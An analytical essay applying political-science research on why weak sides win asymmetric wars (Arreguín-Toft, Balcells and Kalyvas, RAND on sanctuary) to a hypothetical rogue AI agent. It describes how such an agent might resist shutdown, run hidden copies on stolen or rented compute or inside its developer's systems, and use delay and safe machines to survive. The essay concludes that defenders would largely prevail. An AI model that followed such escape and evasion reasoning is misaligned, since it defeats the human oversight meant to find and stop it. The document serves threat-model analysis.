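# Why weak sides win asymmetric wars, and what this implies for a rogue AI agent with few resources

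## What counts as a weak side's victory, and what a rogue AI agent is

In an asymmetric war, one side has far more resources than the other. The side with more, which political scientists call the strong actor, usually wins, but it loses often enough that the losses need explaining. France left Algeria in 1962, the United States left Vietnam in 1973 and the Soviet Union left Afghanistan in 1989, each after years of fighting an opponent with far fewer people and weapons. Scholars have attributed such losses to the weak actor's strategy, its access to safe territory, help from foreign states, its fighters' ability to pass as civilians, and the strong actor's limited willingness to keep fighting.

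A computer program might also have some of these advantages. A rogue AI agent is an AI system that pursues a course of action which no person or organisation has authorised, and that resists attempts to stop it. If it had few resources, it would face governments and companies that have nearly all of them, so insurgency is a natural comparison. How far the comparison holds depends first on what "weak" and "victory" mean in the historical data, where both terms are looser than a reader would assume from the headline statistics.

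### How researchers measure strength

The most widely used figures come from the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft. Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, took the wars in the Correlates of War data set, a standard catalogue of wars since the early nineteenth century, and gave each side a score for material power: its population multiplied by the size of its armed forces when the war began. He then cut the strong side's score in half, because a great power at war in one place still has borders to guard and allies to protect in others. A war counts as asymmetric if

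(strong population × strong forces ÷ 2) ÷ (weak population × weak forces) ≥ 5.

The thresholds of 5 to 1 and 10 to 1 are apparently the same test, since halving the strong side's score turns a ratio of 10 to 1 into 5 to 1. Both numbers appear in the 2001 article and in Arreguín-Toft's 2005 book. *How the Weak Win Wars* sets the disparity at 10 to 1, adjusts it for the strong side's other commitments, and then uses a factor of at least 5.

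In the Vietnam War, for example, the United States had about 194 million people and 2.5 million troops in 1965, and North Vietnam had about 19 million people and 256,000 troops. Multiplying population by troops gives 485 trillion for the United States, which is halved to 242.5 trillion, and just under 4.9 trillion for North Vietnam. The ratio is about 50 to 1. Arreguín-Toft reports 49 to 1 for the two states alone and 53 to 1 when allies that sent combat troops are included.

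Multiplying population by army size widens the measured gap between the sides. The United States had roughly ten times as many people as North Vietnam and roughly ten times as many soldiers, so the product is about 100 to 1, which the halving reduces to 50 to 1. A state with 3.2 times its opponent's population and 3.2 times its army already reaches the threshold of 10 to 1, because 3.2 squared is about ten. So some of the "ten to one" wars in the data may have been fights between countries that differed in size by only a factor of three or four.

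The score leaves out wealth, because no one kept figures for national product before the 1920s. It also leaves out technology, which Arreguín-Toft treats as multiplying or dividing power rather than as part of it. He grants that this distorts some comparisons, most obviously those involving nuclear weapons, but judges the distortion marginal. The score also ignores how much each side sent to the war. The United States never put half its population and half its army into Vietnam, but Arreguín-Toft considers this irrelevant because he wants to know whether the resources a state *could* have used decide the outcome. That is a reasonable question, but it means that a ratio of 50 to 1 compares two countries, and we can infer little from it about the forces that fought.

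The measure is even less reliable for insurgents. Unlike a state, a rebel movement has no census or army list, and its "population" is whoever currently supports it. Arreguín-Toft acknowledges that for many civil and colonial wars, no one recorded how many troops took part. These wars most resemble the contest between a hidden agent and its pursuers.

### How often weak sides win

Weak sides won 28.5 percent of 200 asymmetric wars between 1800 and 2003. Arreguín-Toft divided the wars by date and found that this share rose with each half-century. The last column shows the number of weak-side wins, calculated from his percentages.

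| Period | Asymmetric wars | Won by the weak side | Number of wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 11.8% | 4 |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 20.5% | 16 |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 34.9% | 15 |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 51.2% | 22 |

Arreguín-Toft explains both the defeats and the trend by how the two sides' strategies match, and he reports that the trend looks the same over ten-year or five-year periods. The last figure attracts the most attention because it seems to show that by the late twentieth century weak sides had become slightly more likely to win than strong ones. But weak sides won only 22 of those 43 wars, so if they had won one fewer, strong sides would have held the majority.

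The claim that weak sides now win most of the time also depends on a coding rule. In the 2001 data, Arreguín-Toft recorded only two outcomes: the strong side won, or it did not. Stalemates and wars still under way went into the second group, so a war that nobody won adds to the weak side's total. The list at the end of the article has 44 wars from 1950 onwards with a recorded outcome (the book has 43), and it counts a little over half of them as losses for the strong side. Those losses include Korea (1950–53), which ended in an armistice near the line where it began, as well as the 1965 war between India and Pakistan and the 1969–70 fighting between Israel and Egypt, which both ended in ceasefires. Counting just these three as draws brings the weak sides' share below half, and a stricter reader would find more draws. After this correction, the data would probably still show a rise in the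 weak sides' share since 1800, because it started so low, but they would not show that weak sides now win most of the time.

Whether a war counts as a weak side's victory also depends on when the coder records the outcome. The book counts 200 wars in total, two more than its four periods add up to. The extra two are apparently Afghanistan in 2002 and Iraq in 2003, and the book's percentages only work out if both were coded as victories for the strong side. But the Taliban retook Kabul in 2021. The opposite error is just as easy to make. The 2001 list ends the Tamil rebellion in 1990 with a loss for the strong side, but Sri Lanka's army destroyed the Tamil Tigers nineteen years later.

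The weak sides also differ widely from one another. Japan in its 1904–05 war with Russia and Israel in the Six-Day War of 1967 both count as weak actors. They won in open battle, with regular armies, against larger but less capable ones. They were weak only by the score's definition and had very little in common with a guerrilla band. Because the 28.5 percent figure averages over quite different kinds of war, it doesn't give the odds for an insurgent, let alone for a piece of software.

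Two other features of the sample limit what we can learn from it about a small agent that starts a fight. Arreguín-Toft's scheme assumes that the strong side attacks and the weak side defends, and weak sides began only eleven of the wars on his 2001 list. He also left out the few wars in which the balance of forces moved sharply towards equality before the end. This makes sense for testing whether a large gap in power decides the result, but it excludes cases where the weak side won by growing until it was no longer weak.

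### Surviving, forcing a concession, taking power

A single code for "the strong side did not win" covers at least three outcomes, and people call all of them victory.

The least demanding form of victory is survival, which means the weak side still exists as an organisation that can fight after its opponent has tried to destroy it. Arreguín-Toft doesn't always count survival as a win for the weak side. North Korea survived the Korean War, which he codes as a loss for the strong side. The Chinese communists also survived the government's campaigns of 1930–35, but he codes that war as a win for the strong side. That is reasonable for those five years, but the survivors governed China fourteen years later.

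A weak side gets further if it makes its opponent withdraw or concede something. Vietnam is the standard case. By Arreguín-Toft's account, American forces had defeated the North militarily by 1969, but the North kept fighting at a reduced level until American public opinion brought the troops home in 1973. Adrien Schu, in a French Ministry of Defence reading note on the book, *How the Weak Win Wars. A theory of asymmetric conflict*, takes this admission to mean that each side's will to continue decided the war. Whether or not that explanation is right, the North got the withdrawal it wanted despite losing the battles. Much the same happened in Algeria. The French army defeated the insurgents in the city of Algiers in 1957, partly by torture, but news of its methods turned opinion in France against the war and strengthened resistance in Algeria. France gave up the country a few years later.

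A weak side can also win concessions that fall well short of withdrawal and still count as the loser. Arreguín-Toft finds eight wars, about 4 percent of his list, in which bribes, amnesties, power sharing or political reforms affected the outcome. Of the five he names, he counts four as wins for the strong side, including the Malayan emergency and the Moro conflict in the Philippines, and one, Britain's conflict in Cyprus, as a loss for the strong side.

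Taking power is rarer and harder. It means replacing the opponent as the authority that others obey, as Mao's forces did in China in 1949 and Castro's did in Cuba in 1959. An outside power's withdrawal does not by itself put the weak side in charge. After the Americans left in 1973, North Vietnam still had to defeat the South Vietnamese government, and it took Saigon in 1975. In Cameroon, France granted independence in 1960 to a government that kept fighting the rebels France had fought.

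About a third of the strong-side losses since 1950 in the 2001 list were wars against France, Britain or Portugal in territories they ruled from overseas: Tunisia, Morocco, Algeria, Cyprus, Cameroon, Angola, Guinea-Bissau and Mozambique. In each, the strong side had a home to return to and could survive the loss. These wars are good evidence that weak sides can make a distant ruler leave, but much poorer evidence that they can overthrow an opponent who has nowhere else to go.

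The same three outcomes apply to a rogue AI agent. It survives if at least one copy keeps running, or could start again, despite efforts to remove it. It wins a concession if the people trying to remove it give up the search or grant it something in exchange for peace. It takes power if it starts making decisions that governments and companies now make. An agent could survive without coming close to taking power, so an argument that it could survive does not show that it could win a concession or take power.

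### What a rogue AI agent is

The AI systems in question are large neural networks, called models. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, a very long list of numbers that an automatic training process adjusts until the model performs well. The weights are stored as a computer file, and anyone with that file, the software to run it and enough suitable hardware can run one or more copies of the model. The copies start out identical and can work on different tasks at the same time.

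A model by itself turns an input into an output. It becomes an agent when a program around it gives it a task, carries out the commands it produces (opening a file, sending a message, running some code), feeds back the results and repeats the cycle. An agent can work for hours without a person approving each step. Companies want agents for this reason, but it also means that an agent's actions can drift from what anyone intended.

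The word "rogue" adds two conditions, and both must hold. The first is that no person or organisation has authorised the agent's course of action. An AI system that commits fraud for a criminal is not rogue, because it is doing what its user wants. The second is that the agent resists being stopped, for instance by concealing what it does or by starting copies elsewhere. An agent that exceeds its instructions through a misunderstanding, but halts when told to, is faulty rather than rogue. The definition does not require malice, consciousness or a wish to live. Continuing to run is useful for almost any task, so an agent could resist shutdown just to complete a routine one.

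Such an agent could find itself in either of two situations, and its prospects differ a good deal between them.

In one case, the agent runs on hardware that it has rented or broken into. Its weights must have left the developer's control or been public from the start, as the weights of many models are. No single company can then switch off every copy, but the agent has to keep finding machines and money, and everyone who discovers it has a reason to remove it.

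In the other case, the agent runs inside the systems of its developer, or of a customer who uses the model for ordinary work. Its host supplies the machines and electricity, so the agent needs no hardware of its own, and it may have access to valuable data and code. But the host can read the records and cut the power, so the agent lasts only until the host notices what it is doing and acts. If the agent starts extra copies of itself there without the knowledge or permission of those responsible, those copies are a rogue deployment. The term also covers such copies on machines elsewhere.

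An insurgent faces roughly the same choice between operating from a camp in the hills and taking a job in a ministry. An agent might also start inside its host and later leave, giving up the host's resources in return for independence.

### How little a resource-poor agent has

For an AI system, the nearest equivalent to the population and troops in Arreguín-Toft's score is compute, meaning the processing hardware and running time the system needs to operate. Compute limits how many copies can run at once and how fast each one works. Large models need several specialised processors just to hold their weights, though the same processors can then run many copies at once.

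Researchers usually measure AI computing power in H100-equivalents, converting other chips according to their peak speed relative to the H100, a data-centre processor made by the American company Nvidia. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. Between 12 and 16 million were running, depending on how long installation takes. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, used about 1.7 million, and Google DeepMind used between 1 and 2.5 million. These estimates are rough, and the world total is somewhat low because Epoch AI counts only chips from the five largest designers. An earlier count of 15 million implied over 10 gigawatts of electricity, about twice the consumption of New York City, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute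 hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The stock roughly tripled during 2025, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026. If that has held, the total by October 2026 is more than double the figure at the end of 2025.

A resource-poor agent controls a trivial share of the world's running compute and has little money, no territory and no legal standing. If it had the equivalent of 1,000 H100s, which would be a large theft, it would hold about one part in 12,000 to 16,000 of the compute running at the end of 2025. By contrast, North Vietnam had a tenth of America's people and a tenth of its troops. To hold a tenth of the world's running compute, an agent would have needed 1.2 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, nearly as much as OpenAI had.

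The comparison overstates the defenders' strength in one respect. Most of the world's AI compute is already used to serve customers, choose advertisements and train new models, and its owners would be reluctant to divert it to a search for a rogue agent. Halving the strong side's score, as Arreguín-Toft does, would be far too small a reduction to account for this. By his own reasoning, however, we should count the resources a side could commit, and a few firms could commit a great deal if they chose to. Epoch AI finds that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

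The ratio means something different for an agent inside one of these companies. The agent might work every day on a system of a million processors and still have few resources of its own, because it could use the processors only while the company believed it was doing its job.

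## How the match of strategies decides asymmetric wars

Arreguín-Toft attributes the defeats of strong sides to a mismatch of methods. He argues that the larger side should win when both sides fight in the same way, but that its extra soldiers and weapons count for much less when they fight in different ways. On this view, a rogue AI agent with almost no compute might still do well if it avoided contests that the side with more compute would win.

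### Four strategies and four pairings

Arreguín-Toft defines a strategy as a plan for using armed forces to reach a military or political goal. A direct strategy aims to destroy the opponent's capacity to fight, and an indirect strategy aims to destroy its will to fight. He assumes that the strong side attacks and the weak side defends, so the strong side chooses between direct and indirect attack, and the weak side chooses between direct and indirect defense.

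The strong side can make a direct attack, capturing or destroying the enemy's armed forces to gain control of what they protect. Or it can use barbarism, his term for systematically violating the laws of war. Barbarism includes murdering and torturing civilians, holding them in concentration camps and bombing targets of no military value. A bombing campaign also counts as barbarism if the attacker accepts the civilian deaths and continues bombing after its own damage reports cast serious doubt on whether the campaign works.

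The weak side can mount a direct defence, using its forces to stop the attacker from taking territory, people or resources. This can involve striking first, and Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 is one of his examples. The alternative is guerrilla war, in which part of a society uses fighters who avoid open battle to drain the attacker of soldiers, supplies and, most importantly, time. Guerrillas need safe territory and a supportive population. Because they cannot hold ground, they also leave their farms, towns and families in the enemy's hands, which regular armies try to avoid. After the British captured the Boer capital of Bloemfontein in March 1900, the surviving Boer commanders were closely divided over whether to surrender, and their faith in British restraint tipped them towards guerrilla war. As many as 28,000 Boer women and children then died in British camps.

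Combining the options gives four pairings, each with a predicted winner.

| | Weak side: direct defence | Weak side: guerrilla war |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong side: direct attack** | Strong side wins quickly | Weak side wins slowly |
| **Strong side: barbarism** | Weak side wins slowly | Strong side wins quickly |

When two regular armies meet, both sides roughly agree on what counts as defeat, such as the loss of a capital, and the weak side has no protection from the difference in numbers. A regular army that hunts guerrillas cannot easily tell them from civilians, so it kills civilians, which stimulates resistance. Bombing or blockading a state that defends itself conventionally tends to harden the resolve it was supposed to break, as German bombing did in London. But when the strong side targets the population that supports guerrillas, the guerrillas lose their food, information and replacements.

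That last prediction fits the scheme awkwardly. Barbarism counts as indirect because it targets will, yet Arreguín-Toft expects it to beat guerrillas by destroying their capacity. In his example, the Murid War of 1830–59, Russia conquered the Muslim peoples of the Caucasus through what looks like an attack on capacity. Chechen fighters would strike Russian columns and disappear into the beech forests. Russia cut the forests down until it could bring heavy artillery up to the mountain strongholds, and resistance soon collapsed.

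Jake Hartigan, an American air force officer, noticed the same problem. In *Why the Weak Win Wars* (2009), he proposes sorting strategies strictly by their main aim, so that concentration camps would usually count as a direct attack because they remove people who could otherwise help the enemy. Britain won its campaign against the Boer guerrillas, but this rule would probably change that campaign from a same-approach war, which the strong side should win, to an opposite-approach war, which the strong side should lose.

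### Why delay should favour the weak side

The pairing of strategies matters because it determines how long a war lasts. A side with an overwhelming advantage expects a quick and decisive victory. If its opponent avoids battle, months pass without a result, and the strong side's leaders must either escalate or look increasingly incompetent. Escalation means more casualties, higher taxes and perhaps calling up reserves. Either way, pressure grows at home to end the war, whatever the military situation. A government trying to limit these burdens may resort to barbarism, which spares its own soldiers but risks scandal at home and intervention from abroad.

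Arreguín-Toft takes the idea of political pressure from Andrew Mack, who argued that strong sides lose because they have less at stake. Arreguín-Toft adds that this pressure matters only when victory takes longer than people expected. An article from KKrVA, the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences, describes how the weaker side "converts survival into time and time into leverage."

Nothing in this sequence requires the strong side's army to become weaker. It could keep fighting, and its government decides to stop.

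### What the test found

Arreguín-Toft had enough information to classify 173 of the wars on his list. In 134 of them, the same pairing lasted throughout. In 29, the strategies changed over time, and he used the final pairing. The other ten contained several pairings at once, so he judged which predominated.

The results matched his prediction. Strong sides won 76 percent of same-approach wars, but weak sides won 63 percent of opposite-approach wars. If the pairing had no bearing on the outcome, a difference this large would appear in fewer than one in a thousand samples. Same-approach wars lasted 2.69 years on average, compared with 4.86 years for opposite-approach wars. When he counted each pairing within a war as a separate contest, the difference grew, with weak sides winning 23.1 percent of same-approach contests and 78.4 percent of opposite-approach ones. Foreign aid did not explain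 the pattern, since weak sides that received no outside support were still three times as likely to win opposite-approach contests as same-approach ones.

Opposite-approach wars also became more common. They made up 5.9 percent of asymmetric wars in 1800–1849, 10.1 percent in 1850–1899, 16.1 percent in 1900–1949 and 22.2 percent in 1950–1998. Arreguín-Toft attributes the last increase to imitation. After the Second World War, the United States, its European allies and the Soviet Union built mechanised armies for a war in Europe, while rebels in Algeria, Indochina, Cuba and Malaya copied the guerrilla methods Mao had used to win power in China. Wars between such armies and such rebels were therefore bound to involve opposite approaches.

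Arreguín-Toft also tested his claim in Madden 2000, an American football video game, but his advisers and editors persuaded him to leave the test out of the book. He described it in the discussion under Richardson's (2011) review of the book in *Book Review*. He ran sets of 100 plays, changing only how the two teams' tactics matched, and the match had a statistically significant effect even though the number of players stayed the same. This is poor evidence about war, since the game's programmers decided which plays beat which, but it does separate the effect of matching tactics from the effect of numbers.

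### Most weak-side victories fall outside the theory

The percentages don't show how few opposite-approach wars there were. The following numbers are calculated from the book's figures, as Adrien Schu reproduces them in his French Ministry of Defence note.

| | Wars | Weak side won | Strong side won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same approach | 151 | 35 (23.2%) | 116 |
| Opposite approach | 22 | 14 (63.6%) | 8 |
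| Total | 173 | 49 | 124 |

Weak sides won 49 of these wars, but 35 of those wins (71 percent) came where the strategies matched and the strong side should have won. Weak sides won eight more wars for which Arreguín-Toft recorded no pairing. The mechanism therefore covers 14 of the 57 weak-side victories, about a quarter, or 22 if all eight unclassified wars were opposite-approach.

The match of strategies explains even less of the rise in weak-side victories since 1800. Between the first period and the last, the share of wars in which the two sides used opposite approaches grew by 16.3 percentage points. Weak sides were about 40 points more likely to win these wars than wars in which both sides used the same approach. Multiplying the two figures gives an expected rise of between six and seven points. The actual rise was 39 points, from 11.8 to 51.2 percent, so the growing share of opposite-approach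 wars accounts for roughly a sixth of it.

The 14 weak-side wins in opposite-approach wars include the Greek and Irish wars of independence, Cuba, Mozambique and East Timor. But the list at the end of Arreguín-Toft's article codes four of the best-known guerrilla victories, Indochina, Algeria, Vietnam and Afghanistan, as same-approach wars, so they count against his theory. The coding of Vietnam is apparently a slip, because a note in the same article describes it as opposite-approach. Algeria and Afghanistan probably belong where he put them, because France and the Soviet Union had both turned to barbarism. Moving all four would improve his results to 18 weak-side wins in 26 opposite-approach wars and 31 in 147 same-approach wars, but it would be legitimate only if he had reasons other than who won.

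Other same-approach wins involve no guerrillas. China lost the Second Opium War to Britain and France in 1860 and another war to Japan in 1895. Both are on the list as defeats for the strong side, so Britain, France and Japan must be classed as the weak actors, presumably because China had so many more people. Better weapons and organisation explain these victories more plausibly than any match of strategies.

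Only 22 of the wars were opposite-approach, and weak sides won 63.6 percent of them. The 95 percent confidence interval for that rate runs from about 43 to 80 percent, so the exact odds are very uncertain. The interval for same-approach wars is about 17 to 31 percent. Because the two intervals do not overlap, luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference. A worse limitation is that the published list shows only whether the approaches matched, so readers cannot check how often barbarism defeated guerrillas or failed against a conventional defence.

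A more serious objection, raised by Schu, is that weak sides won 7 percent of same-approach wars in 1800–1849 but 32 percent in 1950–2003. If their prospects improved even where the strategies matched, some other factor must have been helping them. In the 2001 article's list, weak sides won an even larger share of these wars in the later period, 12 of 30, or 40 percent. Three of those 12 wins were actually draws, in Korea, in Kashmir and between Israel and Egypt, but without them the weak side still won a third of the wars.

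The best reply is that the match of strategies could shift the odds within each period while something else, perhaps nationalism or the decline of empires, raised them for every weak side. The list gives this reply mixed support. From 1950 onwards, weak sides won seven of eight opposite-approach wars but only 12 of 30 same-approach ones. Among wars that began in 1900–1949, however, they won two of five opposite-approach wars and about the same share of same-approach ones. Five wars are too few to refute the theory, but the evidence for it is spread very unevenly across the two centuries.

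### Winning the contests and losing the war

The Vietnam War contained all four pairings, and on Arreguín-Toft's reading each went as predicted. In Rolling Thunder, the bombing campaign of 1965–68, the United States tried to make North Vietnam stop supporting guerrillas in the South. The North defended itself with fighter aircraft, radar and missiles, and the campaign failed. He classes this as barbarism against a direct defence. When large regular units fought each other, the Americans won. They did badly when they pursued guerrillas with artillery and air strikes that also killed villagers. They did better with the Phoenix programme, which assassinated leaders of the Viet Cong, the southern guerrillas. He counts this as a mild form of barbarism against guerrilla war.

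Yet the United States left a war that, by his own account, it was winning militarily by 1969, so Schu credits the outcome to will rather than to the match of strategies. Arreguín-Toft can fairly answer that will is the last step in his argument. The contests that the United States lost took years, and by the time its forces had the upper hand, the public had stopped expecting a victory. But this answer makes the theory hard to test, because if a strong side can win on the battlefield and still lose by taking too long, we need to know beforehand how long is too long, and the article gives no figure.

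Hartigan objects that the statistics treat each contest as if the earlier ones had not happened. Early in a war, a side can do itself damage that later successes cannot repair. He recalls that after the Vietnam War an American colonel, Harry Summers, told a North Vietnamese colonel named Tu that the North had never beaten the Americans on the battlefield. Tu replied that this might be so but was also irrelevant.

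Afghanistan is harder for the theory to explain. When conventional operations against the guerrillas failed, Soviet forces turned to barbarism and inflicted severe losses on many insurgent groups. The strategies now matched, so the Soviet Union should have won, but it withdrew in 1989 without a victory. Schu notes that Arreguín-Toft accepts this as a counter-example but denies that it invalidates the theory. A theory about odds can be right despite one exception, but Algeria looks like another. In the discussion under Richardson's review, Arreguín-Toft wrote that barbarism should work in theory but that he had found it does not work in practice. His article contains a better defence, which separates military success from political control. On that reading, barbarism can defeat guerrillas and still make the strong side lose control of the country, as it did in Algeria.

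### The missing strategy: winning civilians over

A government can also fight guerrillas by protecting villagers, treating them well and giving them reasons to side with it. Schu criticises the book for having no category for such a campaign, which is neither a direct attack nor barbarism. A reader of Richardson's review asked whether the theory implied that a strong side could beat guerrillas only by behaving barbarically.

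Arreguín-Toft answered that there is another indirect strategy, conciliation, which he equates with winning hearts and minds. The 2001 article mentions conciliation only in a note, as a way of ending wars rather than winning them. Making it a full strategy would not change his totals much, because he codes all five of his named examples as same-approach, and the strong side won four. Hartigan makes a similar amendment. He points out that an attack on the enemy's will need not involve coercion, and that when Britain promised Malaya independence once the insurgency was over, many people lost their reason to rebel.

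However, the amendment implies that a contest between conciliation and guerrilla war should end quickly, since both would be indirect, and evidence from Vietnam suggests otherwise. The US Marine Corps put combat platoons into villages alongside local volunteers, secured each village and patrolled outwards until the protected areas met. Arreguín-Toft considers this militarily effective, but he says it could succeed only in the long term, and that time favoured the Viet Cong. So conciliation seems to produce the delay that should defeat the strong side. Consistent with this, he advises American leaders to prepare the public for a long war.

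### Why strong sides keep choosing badly

The political scientist Patricia Sullivan, whom Hartigan quotes, finds it odd that strong sides ever lose through a mismatch of strategies. She reasons that a weak side may lack the means to choose the best strategy, but a strong side has them and should simply change its approach to match. Schu similarly argues that governments can learn from other governments, just as rebels can learn from Mao.

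Hartigan uses a game-theoretic model to show that a poorly matched strategy can be a rational choice at the start of a war. It stops being rational as the war goes on, and he attributes persistence with it mainly to "institutional predisposition", an organisation's tendency to fight in the way it prefers. In his view, the American military relies too heavily on direct attack. Arreguín-Toft had already given part of the reason, which is that soldiers, equipment and training suit a particular kind of war and an army cannot exchange them at will. North Vietnam had separate forces for conventional and guerrilla war, so it could switch between them faster than the United States could adapt. This is a good answer to Sullivan, but it moves much of the explanation from the match of strategies to the organisations that choose them.

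### Governments usually win guerrilla wars

The strongest evidence that weak sides can't rely on guerrilla war to win comes from civil wars. *Does Warfare Matter?* (Balcells and Kalyvas, 2014) classifies 147 civil wars from 1944 to 2004 by how the sides fought. In an irregular war, lightly armed rebels use guerrilla methods against a regular army. In a conventional civil war, both sides have heavy weapons and fight along front lines. In the remaining wars, both sides were poorly armed.

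Incumbents won 66 percent of irregular wars and rebels won 11 percent. Another 22 percent ended in draws, in which the incumbent had to concede some of the rebels' demands. In conventional civil wars, rebels won about 40 percent and incumbents won 38 percent. Rebels therefore did best when they were strong enough to fight openly. The same holds if we count draws as defeats for the strong side, as Arreguín-Toft does. Incumbents then lost a third of irregular wars and about 60 percent of conventional ones.

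Guerrilla methods did prolong wars. Irregular wars lasted 113 months on average, compared with 40 for conventional ones, and were still more than twice as long after Balcells and Kalyvas adjusted for factors such as income, terrain and foreign support. The two researchers suspect that people have mistaken this endurance for success, influenced by a few famous cases such as China, Cuba and Vietnam.

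Their results also suggest that delay gets guerrillas a settlement more often than a victory. In their analysis of 131 wars, ten additional years of fighting were associated with a fall of about two-thirds in the odds of an incumbent victory. The odds of a draw rose by a factor of about 2.6, while the odds of a rebel victory barely changed. (These figures convert their monthly estimates into decades.) Delay may not have caused all of this, because an incumbent that can win easily usually wins early, which leaves the hard cases among the long wars.

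Arreguín-Toft could reasonably reply that an irregular war is not necessarily an opposite-approach war, because an incumbent that massacres the guerrillas' supporters is also using an indirect strategy. He would expect such incumbents to win. Also, in most civil wars the government is fighting at home and cannot withdraw, so the political pressure he describes has less effect. The finding about outcomes is less secure than the one about duration. In a second data set, Balcells and Kalyvas again found that incumbents won conventional wars less often, but the difference in rebel victories was no longer statistically clear.

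Outsiders have only partly checked the duration result. *Does Warfare Matter?*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replication attempts, reports that a team reran the original code in 2020 and got the same estimate as the published one, but could not tell from the output how the program had calculated it. The catalogue lists the outcome as "computational issues, not checked."

### A contest over machines rather than will

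In his book, Arreguín-Toft allows that similar dynamics may operate in conflicts other than wars, such as terrorism, trade wars and labour disputes. A rogue AI agent seems at first to fit this pattern. Suppose it runs copies on scattered machines without trying to hold any particular one, while defenders seize or wipe the machines they can find. The defenders are attacking directly and the agent is refusing battle, which resembles the opposite-approach wars that weak sides usually win.

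A rogue agent may be able to delay defeat as guerrillas do, but it can't turn delay into victory in the same way. Guerrillas win when a government that could continue decides that the war is no longer worth the lives and money. Searching for software takes staff time and causes some disruption, but it does not ordinarily cause deaths. The defenders also can't withdraw from a distant territory, because the machines are their own. An agent that only hides puts little pressure on them to stop searching, although they might lose interest if it did no visible harm. If it increased the pressure by damaging services that people depend on, it would be attacking the defenders at home. That would be more like the bombing of London, which stiffened British resolve, than a guerrilla war in a distant colony.

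Defenders also do not have to break the agent's will. The French could defeat the insurgents in Algiers and still face a hostile population that produced more of them. If defenders delete every running copy of an agent and every stored file from which someone could restart it, no population is left to resume the fight, but if they miss one, the agent may come back. The result depends on defenders' capacity to find and remove these copies and files, so the 63.6 percent figure is not useful for estimating an agent's chances.

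One part of the theory still holds, which is that superior force achieves little against a target nobody can locate, whether or not anyone's resolve is weakening. Russia's larger army made little headway against the Murids until it had cleared the forest. Similarly, a defender with thousands of times the agent's compute cannot use it to delete a copy on a machine the defender has not identified. The defender can use the compute to search, which may help a great deal, but the ratio of resources overstates its advantage while finding the agent is the main difficulty.

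Delay might also help an agent in a way that has little to do with politics, by giving it time to make more copies of itself or obtain more money. The defenders could use the same time to improve detection and secure vulnerable machines. The record of wars doesn't show who would gain more. The long irregular wars that Balcells and Kalyvas studied at least suggest caution about assuming the agent would, since more time brought rebels settlements rather than victories. Defenders would probably be less willing to settle with a program than with a movement that speaks for part of the population.

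Large organisations would probably be slow to adapt to a rogue AI agent too. Security teams' tools and habits suit the intruders they already know, and most teams protect a single organisation. If an agent had copies in many organisations, those organisations would have to act together. The agent could also change its approach without retraining an army, much as North Vietnam could switch between its two forces. But defenders can distribute a software update far faster than the United States could rebuild its army for guerrilla war, so we should not expect them to keep using a failing method for eight years.

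The theory does not apply to an agent inside its developer's or a customer's systems until someone notices the agent. Before then, the strong side does not know it has an opponent, so it cannot be disappointed by how long the war lasts. Once the host finds out, the two sides are fighting for control of machines that the host owns and can switch off. Unless the agent has already placed copies elsewhere, this looks like a same-approach war that the strong side wins quickly.

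## Safe territory and outside support

A weak side gains from delay only if it survives in the meantime. Guerrillas who are always running from an army can't train recruits or repair weapons, so they look for places where the army doesn't follow. Writers on guerrilla war call these places sanctuaries, and foreign states often supply both the sanctuary and the weapons insurgents collect there. A rogue AI agent with copies outside its developer's systems would similarly need machines that defenders could not or would not seize.

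### What a sanctuary provides

Arreguín-Toft distinguishes physical sanctuary, such as swamps, mountains and thick forest, from political sanctuary, such as border areas that are weakly defended or controlled by a sympathetic state. An army stays out of physical sanctuary because it cannot operate there. It could usually enter political sanctuary, but doing so might start a war with another country. During the Iraq war, for example, insurgents took refuge in Syria. Connable and Libicki (2010) argue in RAND's *How Insurgencies End* that an American raid large enough to deny them that refuge would have escalated the war and undermined American aims.

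The Taliban used such a refuge to rebuild after American forces and their Afghan allies defeated their army in 2001. The survivors withdrew to the Pakistani city of Quetta and the tribal areas along the border, and by 2006 they had recovered enough to seize several districts in southern Afghanistan. Their leaders directed the war from Pakistan, where the movement also recruited and trained fighters and rested them over the winter. The Taliban soon replaced commanders whom the Americans killed or captured.

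Insurgents have disagreed about how much they need safe territory. Mao thought guerrillas could not last long without bases. Che Guevara, who fought beside Castro in Cuba, came to distrust fixed bases and wanted his fighters to move camp every day. Connable and Libicki judge that his method worked only in Cuba's mountains. The Brazilian theorist Carlos Marighella wrote that urban guerrillas had no fixed base beyond a weapons workshop in a house. The lack of sanctuary badly weakened nearly every urban insurgency in the RAND study.

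Terrain and weak government also affect where insurgencies begin. In *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, Fearon and Laitin (2003) studied 127 civil wars that started between 1945 and 1999, comparing countries and years in which war broke out with those in which it did not. Poverty, political instability, a large population and mountains predicted war, but ethnic and religious diversity did not once they controlled for income. By their estimate, an otherwise typical country that was half mountainous had about a 13 percent chance of civil war in a decade, roughly double the chance for one without mountains. They interpret low income mainly as a sign of a weak state, whose police and army know little about the countryside and struggle to reach it. These results suggest that rough country and poor policing let small bands survive long enough to grow, but they don't measure how often such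 bands go on to win.

Borders can protect insurgents even where the terrain does not. In *Transnational Rebels* (2007) and later work, the political scientist Idean Salehyan found that more than half of the rebel groups active since 1945 had used the territory of other countries. He reasons that borders restrain governments more than rebels, because a government that sends troops across one risks a war with its neighbour. He found that rebellion was more likely beside neighbours that were too weak to expel rebels or were rivals that preferred to keep them, and that conflicts lasted longer when rebels had bases abroad. Hosting rebels also made conflict between the host and the rebels' home state more likely, so a willing host accepts some danger.

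### Win rates with and without sanctuary

The best-known figures on whether sanctuary helps insurgents win come from the RAND study of 89 insurgencies, 16 of which were still under way. Researchers judged whether each insurgency had no sanctuary, voluntary sanctuary (the host state was willing to shelter the insurgents, or at least tolerated them) or involuntary sanctuary (the host would have preferred them gone but could do little about it). The last row, calculated from the study's counts, leaves out mixed and unfinished cases.

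| | No sanctuary | Involuntary sanctuary | Voluntary sanctuary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government won | 13 | 3 | 12 |
| Insurgents won | 3 | 3 | 20 |
| Mixed outcome | 5 | 4 | 10 |
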